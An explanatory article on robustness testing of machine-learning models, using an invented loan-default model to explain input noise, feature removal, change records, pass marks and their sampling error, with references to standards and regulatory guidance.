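# Testing machine-learning models with added noise, removed features and a record of parameter changes

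## The three checks and the terms they use

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Developers choose its general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a set of examples. People who build or review models usually score them on examples not used in training. Because one score leaves many questions about a model unanswered, they often add three further checks. They add noise, meaning small random changes, to the data; remove some of the inputs and measure how much performance falls; and record changes to settings that the training data did not determine.

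### One loan model, three questions

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default, that is, fail to repay, within a year. It has 50,000 past loans, 5% of which ended in default. From these it trains a model, made of many small decision trees, that turns an applicant's income, debts, missed payments, employer and postcode into a probability of default. The lender refuses anyone whose probability lies above a cutoff. (The lender and all its figures are invented.)

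Applicants round, misremember and mistype their incomes, so the lender tests whether the model's output holds when the inputs are slightly wrong. The lender takes loans with known outcomes, adds a random amount to each income and scores the model again. The noise level is the size of that random amount, often expressed as a share of the feature's standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, a noise level of 0.1 means changes of typically about £2,000. The performance drop is the model's score on the unaltered data minus its score on the altered data. The lender can also measure prediction stability by counting how many applicants move across the cutoff. A stable prediction isn't necessarily correct, since the model may wrongly rate an applicant as risky both before and after the noise is added.

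Feature removal shows which inputs the model's performance depends on. The lender might shuffle the income column, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's income, and see how far the score falls. A large drop means that the model relies heavily on income, not that low income causes default.

A change record is a dated log of the choices people made by looking at data other than the training data. Each entry gives the reason for the change, the data consulted, and the scores before and after. For example, in March an analyst raises the maximum depth of the trees from four to six because the deeper trees score better on loans held back for comparison. In April a manager sees the final test results, dislikes the number of refusals and raises the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.20. Without the record, a reviewer cannot tell whether a score came from the lender's first attempt or was the best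 of forty. The excess in a score that comes from reporting the best of several attempts is called selection bias.

### Features, settings and scores

A feature is one input variable that a model uses, such as income in the lender's model, a pixel in an image model or a word in a language model. A parameter is a number inside the model that training sets, such as a weight in a neural network or a split point in one of the lender's trees. A hyperparameter is a setting that people or a search procedure choose, rather than one learned in training. Examples are tree depth and the learning rate, which controls how large a step training takes at each adjustment.

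Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They use training data to fit the parameters, validation data to choose the settings, and test data to estimate the final performance. The EU's AI Act uses much the same division. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's page of definitions, defines validation data as data for evaluating the trained system and tuning its "non-learnable parameters", and testing data as data for independently evaluating the system before it goes on the market. The lender might use 30,000 loans for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

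Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right. It can be misleading when one outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 95% accurate but identifies no defaulters. Lenders therefore often prefer AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here a defaulter) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

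A small example shows how accuracy can change while AUC stays the same. Two defaulters have predicted probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and three people who repaid have 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The defaulter ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a cutoff of 0.25, the model classifies four of the five people correctly. Lowering the cutoff to 0.15 reduces that to three, but the AUC doesn't change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Noise can therefore move a number of applicants across a cutoff while barely changing the AUC, so a reviewer should know whether a reported drop is in accuracy or AUC.

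All these scores describe performance on data that resembles the training data. According to the definitions in ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, developers should select test data independently of the training data but from the same probability distribution. This is sensible for estimating performance, but a good test score is then no evidence about distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Our lender would face a shift if a recession changed who applies for loans. It could also face one if the systems that supply its data changed. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US regulator's draft guidance for makers of medical devices, warns of "data drift", in which the systems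 that feed a device change over time and performance may suffer without users noticing.

### Verification, validation and "validation data"

In engineering, verification means testing whether a model meets its specification, and validation means testing whether it is fit for its use. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, also applies the terms to data. There, the question for validation is "is it the right data?" and the question for verification is "is the data right?" In the report's clinical example for models, testing whether a model is as accurate as a clinician needs is validation. The clinician also needs explanations of the results. The specification covers how the system should produce them, so testing that it does so correctly is verification.

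The distinction is less clear than it looks, because once the clinician's accuracy figure is in the specification, a tester who checks it could fairly call the work verification. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson that the University of York publishes, uses the term broadly to mean supplying auditable evidence that a model will keep meeting its requirements on inputs absent from the training data. Testers can get that evidence by feeding the model chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with expected results, or by proving mathematically that a property holds, typically with a counterexample where it fails. The guidance also recommends tests that are relevant to the model's context. For a self-driving car, it notes, robustness to changes in weather matters more than robustness to changes in image contrast.

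For the lender, the specification might allow the AUC to fall by at most 0.02 at a noise level of 0.1. This limit is a pass mark if the lender sets it before running the test. Running the test is verification. Validation means checking whether applicants' real mistakes resemble random errors of about £2,000, and whether default within a year is the outcome the lender should care about. A model that passes the noise test can still fail on either point.

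"Validation" has two more senses, and both appear in the same documents. Banks use it for the whole review of a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes the soundness of the design, the comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring in use. Robustness to input noise is one of many items in such a review, and *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) places it under the analysis of outcomes. Machine-learning developers use "validation data" to mean the data for tuning, and "validation score" to mean the number they tuned against.

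Because of this clash, the FDA has asked companies not to use "validation" for training and tuning in their submissions. The contents list of the draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the IMDRF, an international forum of medical-device regulators, also separates the activities, with one chapter on model building and tuning and another on verification and validation. The confusion can do harm because a manager who reads that a model "scored 0.82 in validation" may assume the figure came from an independent review, when the developers had spent a month working to raise it. In the sections below, "validation data" means data for tuning, and "validation" alone means the judgement of fitness for use.

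### Two readings of a "parameter change"

Reviewers sometimes ask for a record of "parameter changes outside the training data". The phrase is ambiguous, partly because "parameter" can also mean a hyperparameter. The AI Act's "non-learnable parameters" are what most practitioners call hyperparameters, and ETSI defines hyperparameter tuning as optimising the "parameters" that developers set before learning begins.

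The phrase may mean settings that training does not learn, such as tree depth, the learning rate, the refusal cutoff and the rule for filling in a missing income. For a language model, these would include the standing instructions that come before each user's message and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The phrase may also mean any setting that someone changed after looking at other data, whether validation loans, test loans or customer complaints.

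The two readings overlap but are not identical. An analyst who sets the learning rate from habit, before opening any file, has chosen something that training does not learn, but has not consulted any data. Calibration is the reverse case. The lender fits a small correction on the validation loans so that a predicted risk of 10% matches a default rate of about one in ten. The numbers in that correction are learned, but from data outside the training set. The manager's new cutoff fits both readings. A record that covered only one reading would omit changes a reviewer needs to see, so "change record" below covers both.

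Under the AI Act, the validation set may be part of the training set, with a fixed or variable split. Many developers use a variable split, known as cross-validation. They hold back a different slice of the data in each round, fit the model on the rest, and average the scores across rounds. Each loan is therefore used for fitting in some rounds and for tuning in another. With cross-validation, data count as "outside the training data" in a given round if they were not used to fit the parameters in that round, and the record should include the split.

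### The finished model and the retrained one

Some noise and removal tests change the inputs to a trained model and leave the model as it is. Others change the training data and then fit a new model, which is called retraining. How to read a result depends on which kind of test produced it. The scores may look alike, but a score obtained after retraining describes the new model rather than the original.

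Suppose the finished loan model has an AUC of 0.80 on the test loans, which falls to 0.74 when the lender shuffles the income column. The lender then deletes that column from all the data and trains a new model, which has an AUC of 0.79. The finished model depends on income, since shuffling lowers its AUC by 0.06. Retraining without income lowers the AUC by only 0.01 because the new model can recover most of the same information from employer, debts and postcode. The 0.06 is the relevant figure for someone worried about errors in the income field of the system now in use. A lender deciding whether to stop collecting incomes should use the 0.01, but should repeat the training several times before trusting it, since training usually involves randomness and a difference that small could be due to chance.

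Retraining a model without a feature also does not necessarily remove the information that feature carried. Adel and colleagues give the example of models that predict whether released prisoners will reoffend. Even after developers delete race from the data, deep models can infer it with high precision, mainly from neighbourhood and address.

| What the lender does | What the new score describes |
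|---|---|
| Adds noise to incomes in the test loans | The finished model, on worse inputs |
| Shuffles incomes among the test loans | The finished model, without usable incomes |
| Moves the refusal cutoff | The finished model, under a new decision rule |
| Adds noise to incomes in the training loans and fits again | A new model |
| Deletes the income column and fits again | A new model |
| Changes the tree depth and fits again | A new model |

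Access and cost often determine which kind of test is possible. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may only be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. This is called black-box access, and it is enough for most tests of a finished model. An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a commercial toolkit that relies on this kind of access, the safeAI-kit from the consultancy IABG. The evaluators need annotated images, black-box access to a trained model and information about the test scenarios. Most of their methods use only the model's outputs, so they do not require retraining the model.

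### An example from defence

The same annex, dated May 2025, briefly illustrates how an organisation can assign checks to stages of development, but it is not a standard. The European Defence Agency presents the parent white paper as "food for thought" from experts in industry, universities and defence ministries. The white paper's working group lays out ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, from first idea to monitoring in service, each with its own review.

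From Level 1, when experiments are small and untidy code is still acceptable, the group wants version numbers for code, models and data sets, because gaps in that history cause problems later. At Level 4, the developers move to real, representative data and must describe how noisy real-world data differ from clean research data. Level 6 adds tests of local robustness, which check whether the output stays stable for inputs close to a given one. At Level 7, where the model joins a larger system, the group asks for a "golden data set", a fixed set for checking every version, and for metamorphic tests, which check a relation between several outputs without needing the right answer for any of them. For example, the lender could check that if two applications differ only in the number of missed payments, the one with more does not get the lower risk.

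In a companion annex on properties of trustworthy systems, the European Defence Agency working group says under "testability" that testers should be able to add noise, modify input features, and adjust hyperparameters or the selection of features. A log of changes appears elsewhere in that annex, as a protection against tampering, so the group does not present noise, feature removal and change records as a set. In the annex on risk, the group treats random noise on inputs and a smaller number of features as defences against attackers. A report that mentions "input noise" may therefore be describing part of the product rather than a test.

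At Level 9, the European Defence Agency group also requires anyone who changes a component of the deployed version to return it to Level 7 or earlier and repeat the reviews. Any lender could adopt this rule. If the analyst deepens the trees after launch, the lender has a new model, and last year's noise and removal results do not apply to it.

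## Setting the test conditions and the pass mark

The result of a noise test depends on how much noise the tester adds, which cases the tester uses and how the tester scores them. A lender that tries several noise levels and metrics before choosing a pass mark can nearly always find a combination that its model passes. Testers should therefore write down six things before they run anything. For the loan model, the plan might look like this:

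| Item | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Domain of use | Online applications for personal loans of £1,000 to £25,000 |
| Disturbance | Applicants misstate their income |
| Size | Random errors with a standard deviation of £2,000, a noise level of 0.1 |
| Metric | AUC, accuracy at the refusal cutoff, and the share of decisions that change |
| Expected response | The decision to lend or refuse stays the same |
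| Pass mark | AUC falls by at most 0.02, accuracy falls by at most 3 percentage points, and at most 5% of decisions change |

A draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, covers all six. It describes statistical tests of robustness, meaning a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions get worse. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) dated the draft 8 December 2025 and lists it as under development with voting closed. Serbia's standards institute dates that stage to 28 April 2026 in its catalogue entry (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*). A company can use the method, but it cannot yet claim to comply with a published standard. The draft covers only neural networks, whereas the lender's model is made of decision trees. The parts described below still work for trees because they only compare outputs.

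### The domain and its disturbances

A model's domain is the range of inputs its developers intend it to handle. In-domain robustness is how well the model performs under unusual conditions within that range, and out-of-domain robustness is how well it performs outside it. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. A cheap microphone or people talking in the background are in-domain problems, while a speaker of Austrian German is out of domain. Developers can test the system on Austrian speakers without promising that it works for them, and users can learn from the result what to expect.

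A change in the mix of cases also counts as out of domain, even when each case is familiar. ISO describes a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose it gets 95% of men's words right and 85% of women's. Its overall score rises from 90% to 93%, although the model and its accuracy for each group are unchanged. The lender would see the same effect if more of its applicants were self-employed.

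ISO describes two ways to find the disturbances that matter. At the start of a project, developers should list the conditions that could occur in the model's domain. A maker of self-driving cars might list kinds of weather, lighting and road, while the lender would go through the application form and ask how each entry could be wrong. Later, developers can start from failures seen in the field, which the lender would look for in its complaints file.

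Testers should base the size of the disturbance on measured errors where possible. Suppose the lender compares 500 applications with payslips. In ten, the applicant entered monthly instead of annual income, which turns £30,000 into £2,500. In the other 490, the errors have a standard deviation of about £2,000. Random noise with that standard deviation represents these errors well but does not represent the monthly incomes, which need their own test. ISO requires testers to examine each disturbance separately where they can, and then in combinations that make sense, such as a wrong income together with a missing employer.

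A disturbance can be easy to generate but unrealistic. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, gives the example of a system that sorts complaints into true and false in its non-binding guide to robustness. The testers select equal numbers of each and make new versions by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad list of Spanish words. If one of the ten words changed in a 200-word complaint is "not", or the name of the stolen object, the new text may be a different complaint, and the system could be right to change its answer. Someone should read a sample of the altered complaints before anyone counts changed answers as failures. The equal split is also unlikely to match the mix in real use, so the testers should report results for true and false complaints separately.

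### What the output should do

The plan must also specify how a robust model would respond to the disturbance. ISO uses "stability" for output that does not change under a given disturbance, and "sensitivity" for output that may change but must stay within set limits. An image classifier has a stability requirement if it must still output "car" after someone rotates the picture by five degrees. AESIA's example of sensitivity is an insulin pump whose dose may vary with the inputs but must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits.

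AESIA defines stability as the degree to which output may change "in a controlled manner", which is close to its definition of sensitivity but different from ISO's definition of stability. A statement that a model "passed the stability test" could therefore mean that no output changed or that the outputs changed only a little, so it is safer to specify the permitted change.

The lender's choice between requiring a stable decision and requiring a stable predicted risk matters most near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.20, an applicant whose predicted risk moves from 0.199 to 0.201 goes from approval to refusal. Another applicant's risk might jump from 0.30 to 0.45 without changing the decision. A lender that uses the model only to approve or refuse applicants should test whether the decision changes. If it also uses the predicted risk to set interest rates, it should limit how far that risk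 may move.

Sometimes a change to the input should change the output. ISO mentions a test for systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The tester adds a positive phrase to the end, and the system's confidence that the text is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount. Similarly, an applicant who really earns £15,000 less should usually get a different risk estimate. If a lender required the output to stay the same despite income errors of that size, its test would favour models that ignore income.

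The right response may also be to hand the case to a person. ISO accepts this as a way to achieve robustness, and the test then measures how reliably the system detects the cases it should hand over. AESIA describes a system that ranks employees for promotion and lists those with less data on file than average, so that staff can fill the gaps.

### Choosing the metric and fixing the pass mark in time

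ISO's draft has two main kinds of pass mark. One limits the performance drop, and the other limits the failure rate, which is the share of test cases where the output did not respond as the plan required. (ISO words the rule for performance drops as a comparison of in-domain with out-of-domain data, but its own example, random noise added to the inputs, fits an in-domain test equally well.)

The tester needs to know the right answers to calculate a performance drop, but often doesn't need them for a failure rate, which only compares the output before and after the disturbance. The lender, which has to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, can therefore measure how many of last week's decisions change under noise, but not whether those decisions were correct. Some other robustness measures can't be used to set a pass mark. For example, ISO advises using estimates of the smallest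 disturbance that would flip a decision only to compare models with each other.

Under the draft, developers set and justify their thresholds before the assessment, at the start of the project. If they don't, they must set them during design and development, still before the assessment, taking into account the model's baseline performance. Once the model is in use, ISO requires regular checks on fresh data against the same thresholds. It also recommends rechecking the thresholds if engineers convert the model to a lower numerical precision to suit particular hardware.

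AESIA's method has six steps: set the requirements and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide. If the model is not robust enough, the developers change the objectives, metrics, experiments or other measures and repeat the process until they reach the goal. This is reasonable during development but risky for judging the finished model, because a lender that repeats the cycle ten times on the same loans will have adapted its model, and perhaps its test, to those loans. The lender should keep some loans out of the cycle and use them only once, for the final assessment.

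### Sampling error in a measured drop

Suppose the lender runs the planned noise test on 1,000 of its test loans. Noise turns 40 decisions from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points, less than the 3-point pass mark. ISO's draft would count this as a pass, since a system "shall be considered robust" if the measured drop is below the threshold. The rule makes no allowance for chance, although a different 1,000 loans would have given a somewhat different drop.

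Each loan gets a score of 1 if noise changed a correct decision to a wrong one, −1 if it changed a wrong decision to a correct one, and 0 if the decision stayed the same. The drop in accuracy is the average of these scores.

- Average: (40 − 15) ÷ 1,000 = 0.025
- Variance (the average squared score minus the square of the average): 55 ÷ 1,000 − 0.025² = 0.054375
- Standard error: √(0.054375 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0074
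- 95% interval: 0.025 ± 1.96 × 0.0074, or about 0.011 to 0.039

The data are therefore compatible with a true drop of about 1.1 to 3.9 points. Since that range includes the pass mark of 3 points, the result is inconclusive. The share of changed decisions is also inconclusive, because it is 5.5% with an interval of roughly 4.1% to 6.9%, which includes the lender's limit of 5%.

A sensible plan sets the rules for passing in advance. The model passes if the whole interval lies below the pass mark and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes the pass mark, the lender tests more loans, and the plan should state whether the model may be used in the meantime.

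The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. For a measured drop of 2.5 points to lie clearly below 3, the margin has to shrink from about 1.4 points to less than 0.5. If decisions keep changing at the same rates, that takes 1.96² × 0.054375 ÷ 0.005², or about 8,400 loans. But if the true drop is exactly 2.5 points, about half of all samples of that size will show a larger drop and fail to establish that it is below 3. Around 17,000 loans would give an 80% chance of a clear pass. The lender has 10,000 test loans. If it found the same proportions in all of them, the interval would run from 2.04 to 2.96 points, just below 3.

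Adding ten different random errors to each of the same 1,000 loans averages out chance variation in the noise, but the lender still has only 1,000 borrowers, not 10,000.

The calculation works only when the tester scores the same cases with and without the disturbance. ISO calls such matched cases minimal pairs. Its draft also allows two separate sets of data, one collected in normal conditions and one in abnormal conditions. The uncertainty is then larger because the two sets contain different people. If accuracy were 90% on one set of 1,000 loans and 87.5% on another, the interval for the same 2.5-point drop would run from −0.3 to 5.3 points, so the lender couldn't be sure that there was a drop.

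Small groups raise a similar problem. ISO requires testers to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold. If the test data include only 300 self-employed applicants, and decisions about them change at the same rates as decisions about everyone else, the interval for that group runs from about −0.1 to 5.1 points.

AUC is not an average of one score per loan, so its interval requires another method, commonly the bootstrap. The lender draws loans at random from its test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new set of the original size. It calculates AUC with and without noise on that set and records the difference. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences serves as the interval. With defaults at 5%, a sample of 1,000 loans has only about 50 defaulters, so the interval may be wide.

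### Who asks for these tests

In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that advised banks to check how small changes in inputs and parameter values affect a model's output. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, so a test plan that still cites SR 11-7 as its authority is out of date. SR 26-2 does not recommend checking the effect of small changes. It mentions other kinds of testing, such as tests on data from a later period and comparisons of alternative assumptions, and it refers to performance thresholds set by the bank itself.

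SR 26-2 is also not binding. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of models. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI and agentic AI, so it offers no test for a language model that summarises loan applications. In its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, one of the other two agencies, also withdraws guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models and reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

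EU law requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no numerical threshold. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. Mistyped incomes seem to fall under this, but the article doesn't prescribe a noise test. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to do the same for robustness.

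According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the duty does not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the Annex III uses. The original date for those uses was 2 August 2026, so a lender with customers in the EU has 16 more months to comply.

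The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late standards as one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the only such standard for high-risk systems so far concerns quality management. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a European standard for robustness. AESIA's guide, written to help companies while they wait for standards, also leaves the thresholds to the provider.

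### Justifying a pass mark when no standard gives a number

Without an official figure, the lender has to justify its own, and ISO's draft requires it to document the reasoning. It should start with the harm that a drop in performance would cause. Suppose the lender handles 20,000 applications a year, and noise lowers accuracy by 3 points. It would then make 600 more wrong decisions. Suppose each borrower who defaults costs £4,000, and each good applicant turned away costs £300 in lost profit. The 600 errors would cost £2.4 million if they were all bad loans, but £180,000 if they were all wrongful refusals. A single limit on accuracy treats these errors as equal, so the lender should set a separate limit for each type. The £300 covers only the lender's loss, so the lender should also consider the harm to the applicant. The errors in AESIA's complaints example are also unequal, since the agency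 considers it especially serious to classify a true complaint as false.

The lender can also compare the model with the one it would replace. Suppose noise lowers the old model's accuracy from 86% to 84%, and the new model's from 90% to 87.5%. A pass mark of 2 points, copied from the old model's result, would reject the new model even though it is more accurate under noise. A limit on the drop would also pass a model that approves everybody, because noise never changes its decisions. The limit should therefore be combined with a minimum score under noise, preferably in AUC, since a model that approves everybody would also do well on accuracy.

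The test also has to be able to confirm the pass mark. With 1,000 loans and about 55 changed decisions, the margin of error is 1.4 points. A pass mark of 1 point would be almost useless, because the model could pass clearly only if noise appeared to improve it. The lender would have to collect more loans or accept a looser limit, and should report which it did.

The people who built the model benefit from a generous limit, so someone else should approve it. The Federal Reserve describes "effective challenge" as critical review by experts who are independent of the work and have enough standing to get things changed. Such a reviewer can ask why the limit is 3 points and not 2, which is easiest to answer honestly before anyone knows the result. If the lender later decides that 3 points was the wrong limit, it should keep the original verdict on file, record the new limit and the reason for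 it, and test the model against that limit on loans it has not yet used.

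## Adding noise to a trained model's inputs

To run a noise test on a finished model, the tester needs only test cases, their known outcomes and a way to get predictions. For the lender's planned test of income errors, the steps are:

1. Score the model on the unaltered test loans and keep every prediction.
2. Copy the test set and add a new random error to each income in the copy. Leave the recorded outcomes as they are.
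3. Run the copy through the model and record the score and every prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random errors.
5. Raise the noise level and repeat steps 2 to 4, for example at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.
6. Plot the score against the noise level, with the spread among the copies at each level.

Step 2 assumes that the noise doesn't change the right answer. This holds for a misstated income, because typing the wrong figure doesn't change whether the borrower repays. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the same assumption for photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. The assumption fails once an image is so noisy that nobody could say what it shows.

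The number of noisy copies varies between sources. *Robustness*, part of the user guide to PiML, a Python toolbox for testing models, describes making ten at each noise level. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), a study from the US bank Wells Fargo, uses 100 noisy copies of every case. Testing 10,000 loans at four noise levels, with 100 copies of each loan per level, requires four million predictions, which takes little computation for a set of decision trees but a lot for a large language model.

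Developers can use the same loop earlier, to choose between models. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025) do this for clinical data sets with few patients in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*. They make many noisy versions of the validation set, each containing every patient the same number of times, so the share of sick patients doesn't change. They then rank the candidate models by a cautious summary of their scores, such as the 25th percentile. The chosen model still needs a final test on cases that weren't used to train or select it.

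### Reading the curve

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) drew noise curves for small neural networks on five data sets, raising the noise level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each level, they estimated a bound that the model's squared error stays below with 95% probability. The S-shaped curves they fitted are flat at first, where small noise does little harm, then become steep, and then level off once the noise has overwhelmed the signal and adding more does little further harm.

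They divide each bound by the network's error without noise so that they can compare unlike data sets, but the ratio can be misleading when those errors differ widely. With noise on every numeric feature, the bound for a network that reads handwritten digits doubles at a noise level of 0.15, while the bound for a heart-disease network has not quite doubled at 1.0. But without noise, the digit network's error is 0.014 and the heart-disease network's is 0.106, so even the digit network's doubled bound is only about a quarter of the heart-disease network's error on clean data.

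Levene and Harris also calculate an index from the shape of the curve alone. It ranks a network for US cancer deaths as the most robust of the five, even though that network's bound doubles at a noise level of 0.055, a lower level than for any of the others. The index does not include the height of the curve, which is what a pass mark limits, so a lender should plot the score itself.

Curves for different models can also cross. *Enjoy the Silence*, a blog post with a short code example, trains three models on artificial data. Without noise, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) is the most accurate and logistic regression the least, but under heavy noise logistic regression is the most accurate. Which model is better therefore depends on how much noise the real data contain.

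### Noise for numeric features

The usual method adds Gaussian noise, meaning draws from a normal distribution, scaled to each feature:

new value = old value + noise level × standard deviation of the feature × z

Here z is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000 and the noise level is 0.1, a draw of −0.6 changes an income of £30,000 to £28,800. About 99.7% of draws lie between −3 and 3, so nearly all incomes change by less than £6,000.

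Some testers give the noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a lower figure means more noise. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) set the noise variance to the feature's variance times 10^(−dB/10). A ratio of 20 decibels is therefore a noise level of 0.1, 10 decibels is about 0.32, and 0 decibels is 1.

When adding noise to several features, the tester must decide whether their errors should move together. Independent noise uses a separate draw for each feature. Correlated noise gives each feature the same amount of noise but copies the correlations in the data. If two monthly bills usually rise and fall together, so do their errors. Prakash R and colleagues prefer correlated noise because it keeps the altered cases realistic, though they find that the choice matters little at low noise levels unless some features are highly correlated. The choice also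 depends on the source of the error. Two typing mistakes on a form are probably unrelated even if the true values are related, but a fault in the system that supplies all the bills would move their errors together.

A single noise size can be too large in one part of the data and too small in another. If most of the lender's applicants earn between £20,000 and £40,000, an error of £2,000 moves one of them past many others in the income ranking, but it barely changes the rank of someone among the few who earn over £150,000. The adaptive method of Prakash R and colleagues sorts a feature's values into bins with equal numbers of cases, measures the spread in each bin, smooths these measurements across neighbouring bins, and adds less noise where values lie close together.

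PiML can also add noise to a value's rank. In its example, ten sorted values run 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40, 50. Adding noise of 0.12 to the 3 at the 0.7 quantile gives 0.82, which PiML rounds to the nearest available quantile, 0.8, where the value is 40. The method always produces values that exist in the data, but a small change in rank can cause a very large change in value.

Some errors grow with the quantity being reported or measured. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026), a study of models that classify particle jets, multiplies each particle's momentum by 1 plus a random error and plots AUC against the size of that error. The same kind of noise would suit incomes that applicants round to the nearest 5%.

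Noise can push a value outside its possible range. Prakash R and colleagues move such values back to the smallest or largest value in the original data. They also round whole-number features after adding noise, since a model's output for 1.3 missed payments is irrelevant. Rounding can remove all the noise. If missed payments have a standard deviation of 0.8, a noise level of 0.1 gives errors with a standard deviation of about 0.08. An error has to reach 0.5, more than six of these smaller standard deviations, to change the count. In practice no count would change, and the model would look perfectly robust to errors in this feature. The Wells Fargo researchers increased the noise for whole-number features for this reason. A lender could instead estimate how often the count is wrong in real files and move it up or down by one in that share of cases.

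### Noise for categories

Noise can change an income slightly, but categories such as employer or marital status have no order and no distance between them, so they have no equivalent of a change of a tenth of a standard deviation. Levene and Harris leave categories unchanged for this reason. Prakash R and colleagues also advise caution, because the group a category identifies often differs in other features too. If a tester changes the season from winter to summer but leaves the temperature at freezing, the model receives a case that would never occur.

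Where categories do contain errors, the simplest method is shuffling, which replaces some values with random draws according to how common each category is. In PiML's version, the share of cases that change is smaller than the noise setting, because a draw can return the original category. Suppose the categories A, B and C make up 30%, 30% and 40% of cases, and the tester sets the noise to 0.3. PiML selects 30% of cases for a new draw, but 34% of those draws return the original category, so only about 20% of cases change. Zhang and colleagues always draw a different category, so their setting equals the share of cases that change. For ordered categories, such as "low", "medium" and "high", they make nearby levels more likely than distant ones.

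Prakash R and colleagues propose a way to make smaller moves between unordered categories, treating two categories as similar if their average outcomes are similar. In their data on credit-card customers in Taiwan, the default rate was 23.5% for university graduates, 25.6% for people whose education ended at high school, 19.7% for those who went to graduate school and 7.7% for "others". A move from university to high school therefore counts as smaller than a move from university to graduate school, and a move from university to "others" counts as much larger.

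For each feature, they rescale these differences so that the largest is 1. They then add up the differences across all the categorical features and allow only changes whose total stays within a limit. A new combination of categories must also occur somewhere in the training data, which excludes, for example, a Sunday that is also a working day. This produces gentler noise than shuffling, but it doesn't reproduce the mistakes people make, because a clerk who picks the wrong line in a menu is as likely to land on a category with a very different default rate as on one with a similar rate. A table of real mix-ups would be better than either method for testing data-entry errors.

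### Images, sound and text

For images, the closest equivalent is sensor noise, the random speckle a camera adds in poor light. Testers usually add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel and clip the results to the valid range. The rule for tables may not suit images. Levene and Harris scale the noise to each pixel's standard deviation across the data set. In centred images of handwritten digits, pixels at the edge are almost always black, so their standard deviation is close to zero and they get almost no noise, although a real sensor would add speckle there too.

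For sound, the tester mixes background noise into each recording at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 10 decibels it has ten times the power. Artificial hiss is easy to generate, but recordings of traffic or other people talking are a better test for a speech recogniser that people will use in the street.

For text, Khomiakov and Frellsen imitate typing errors. They choose words at random, with a probability that rises with the noise level, and alter each one by dropping it, swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, or inserting or deleting a character. Dropping a word is more likely than misspelling it to change what the right answer is.

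Khomiakov and Frellsen used these methods to decide whether OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini could be trusted to label data. They gave it 20 labelled examples, ran five trials at each noise level, fitted a straight line to the scores and tested whether the line sloped downwards. Accuracy fell significantly on all four text data sets. On tables, where they added Gaussian noise, accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks, and the score fell on 5 of 21 tasks where the answer was a number.

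The flat lines on so many tables are a sign of robustness only where the model also scores well on clean data. In a follow-up on 124 of the classification data sets, the model tended to score lower on clean data where its line had been flat. The researchers suggest that it may rely on memorised patterns or weak cues in those cases. It may also have had little accuracy to lose, since a model that is close to guessing can't get much worse.

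### Performance drop and prediction stability

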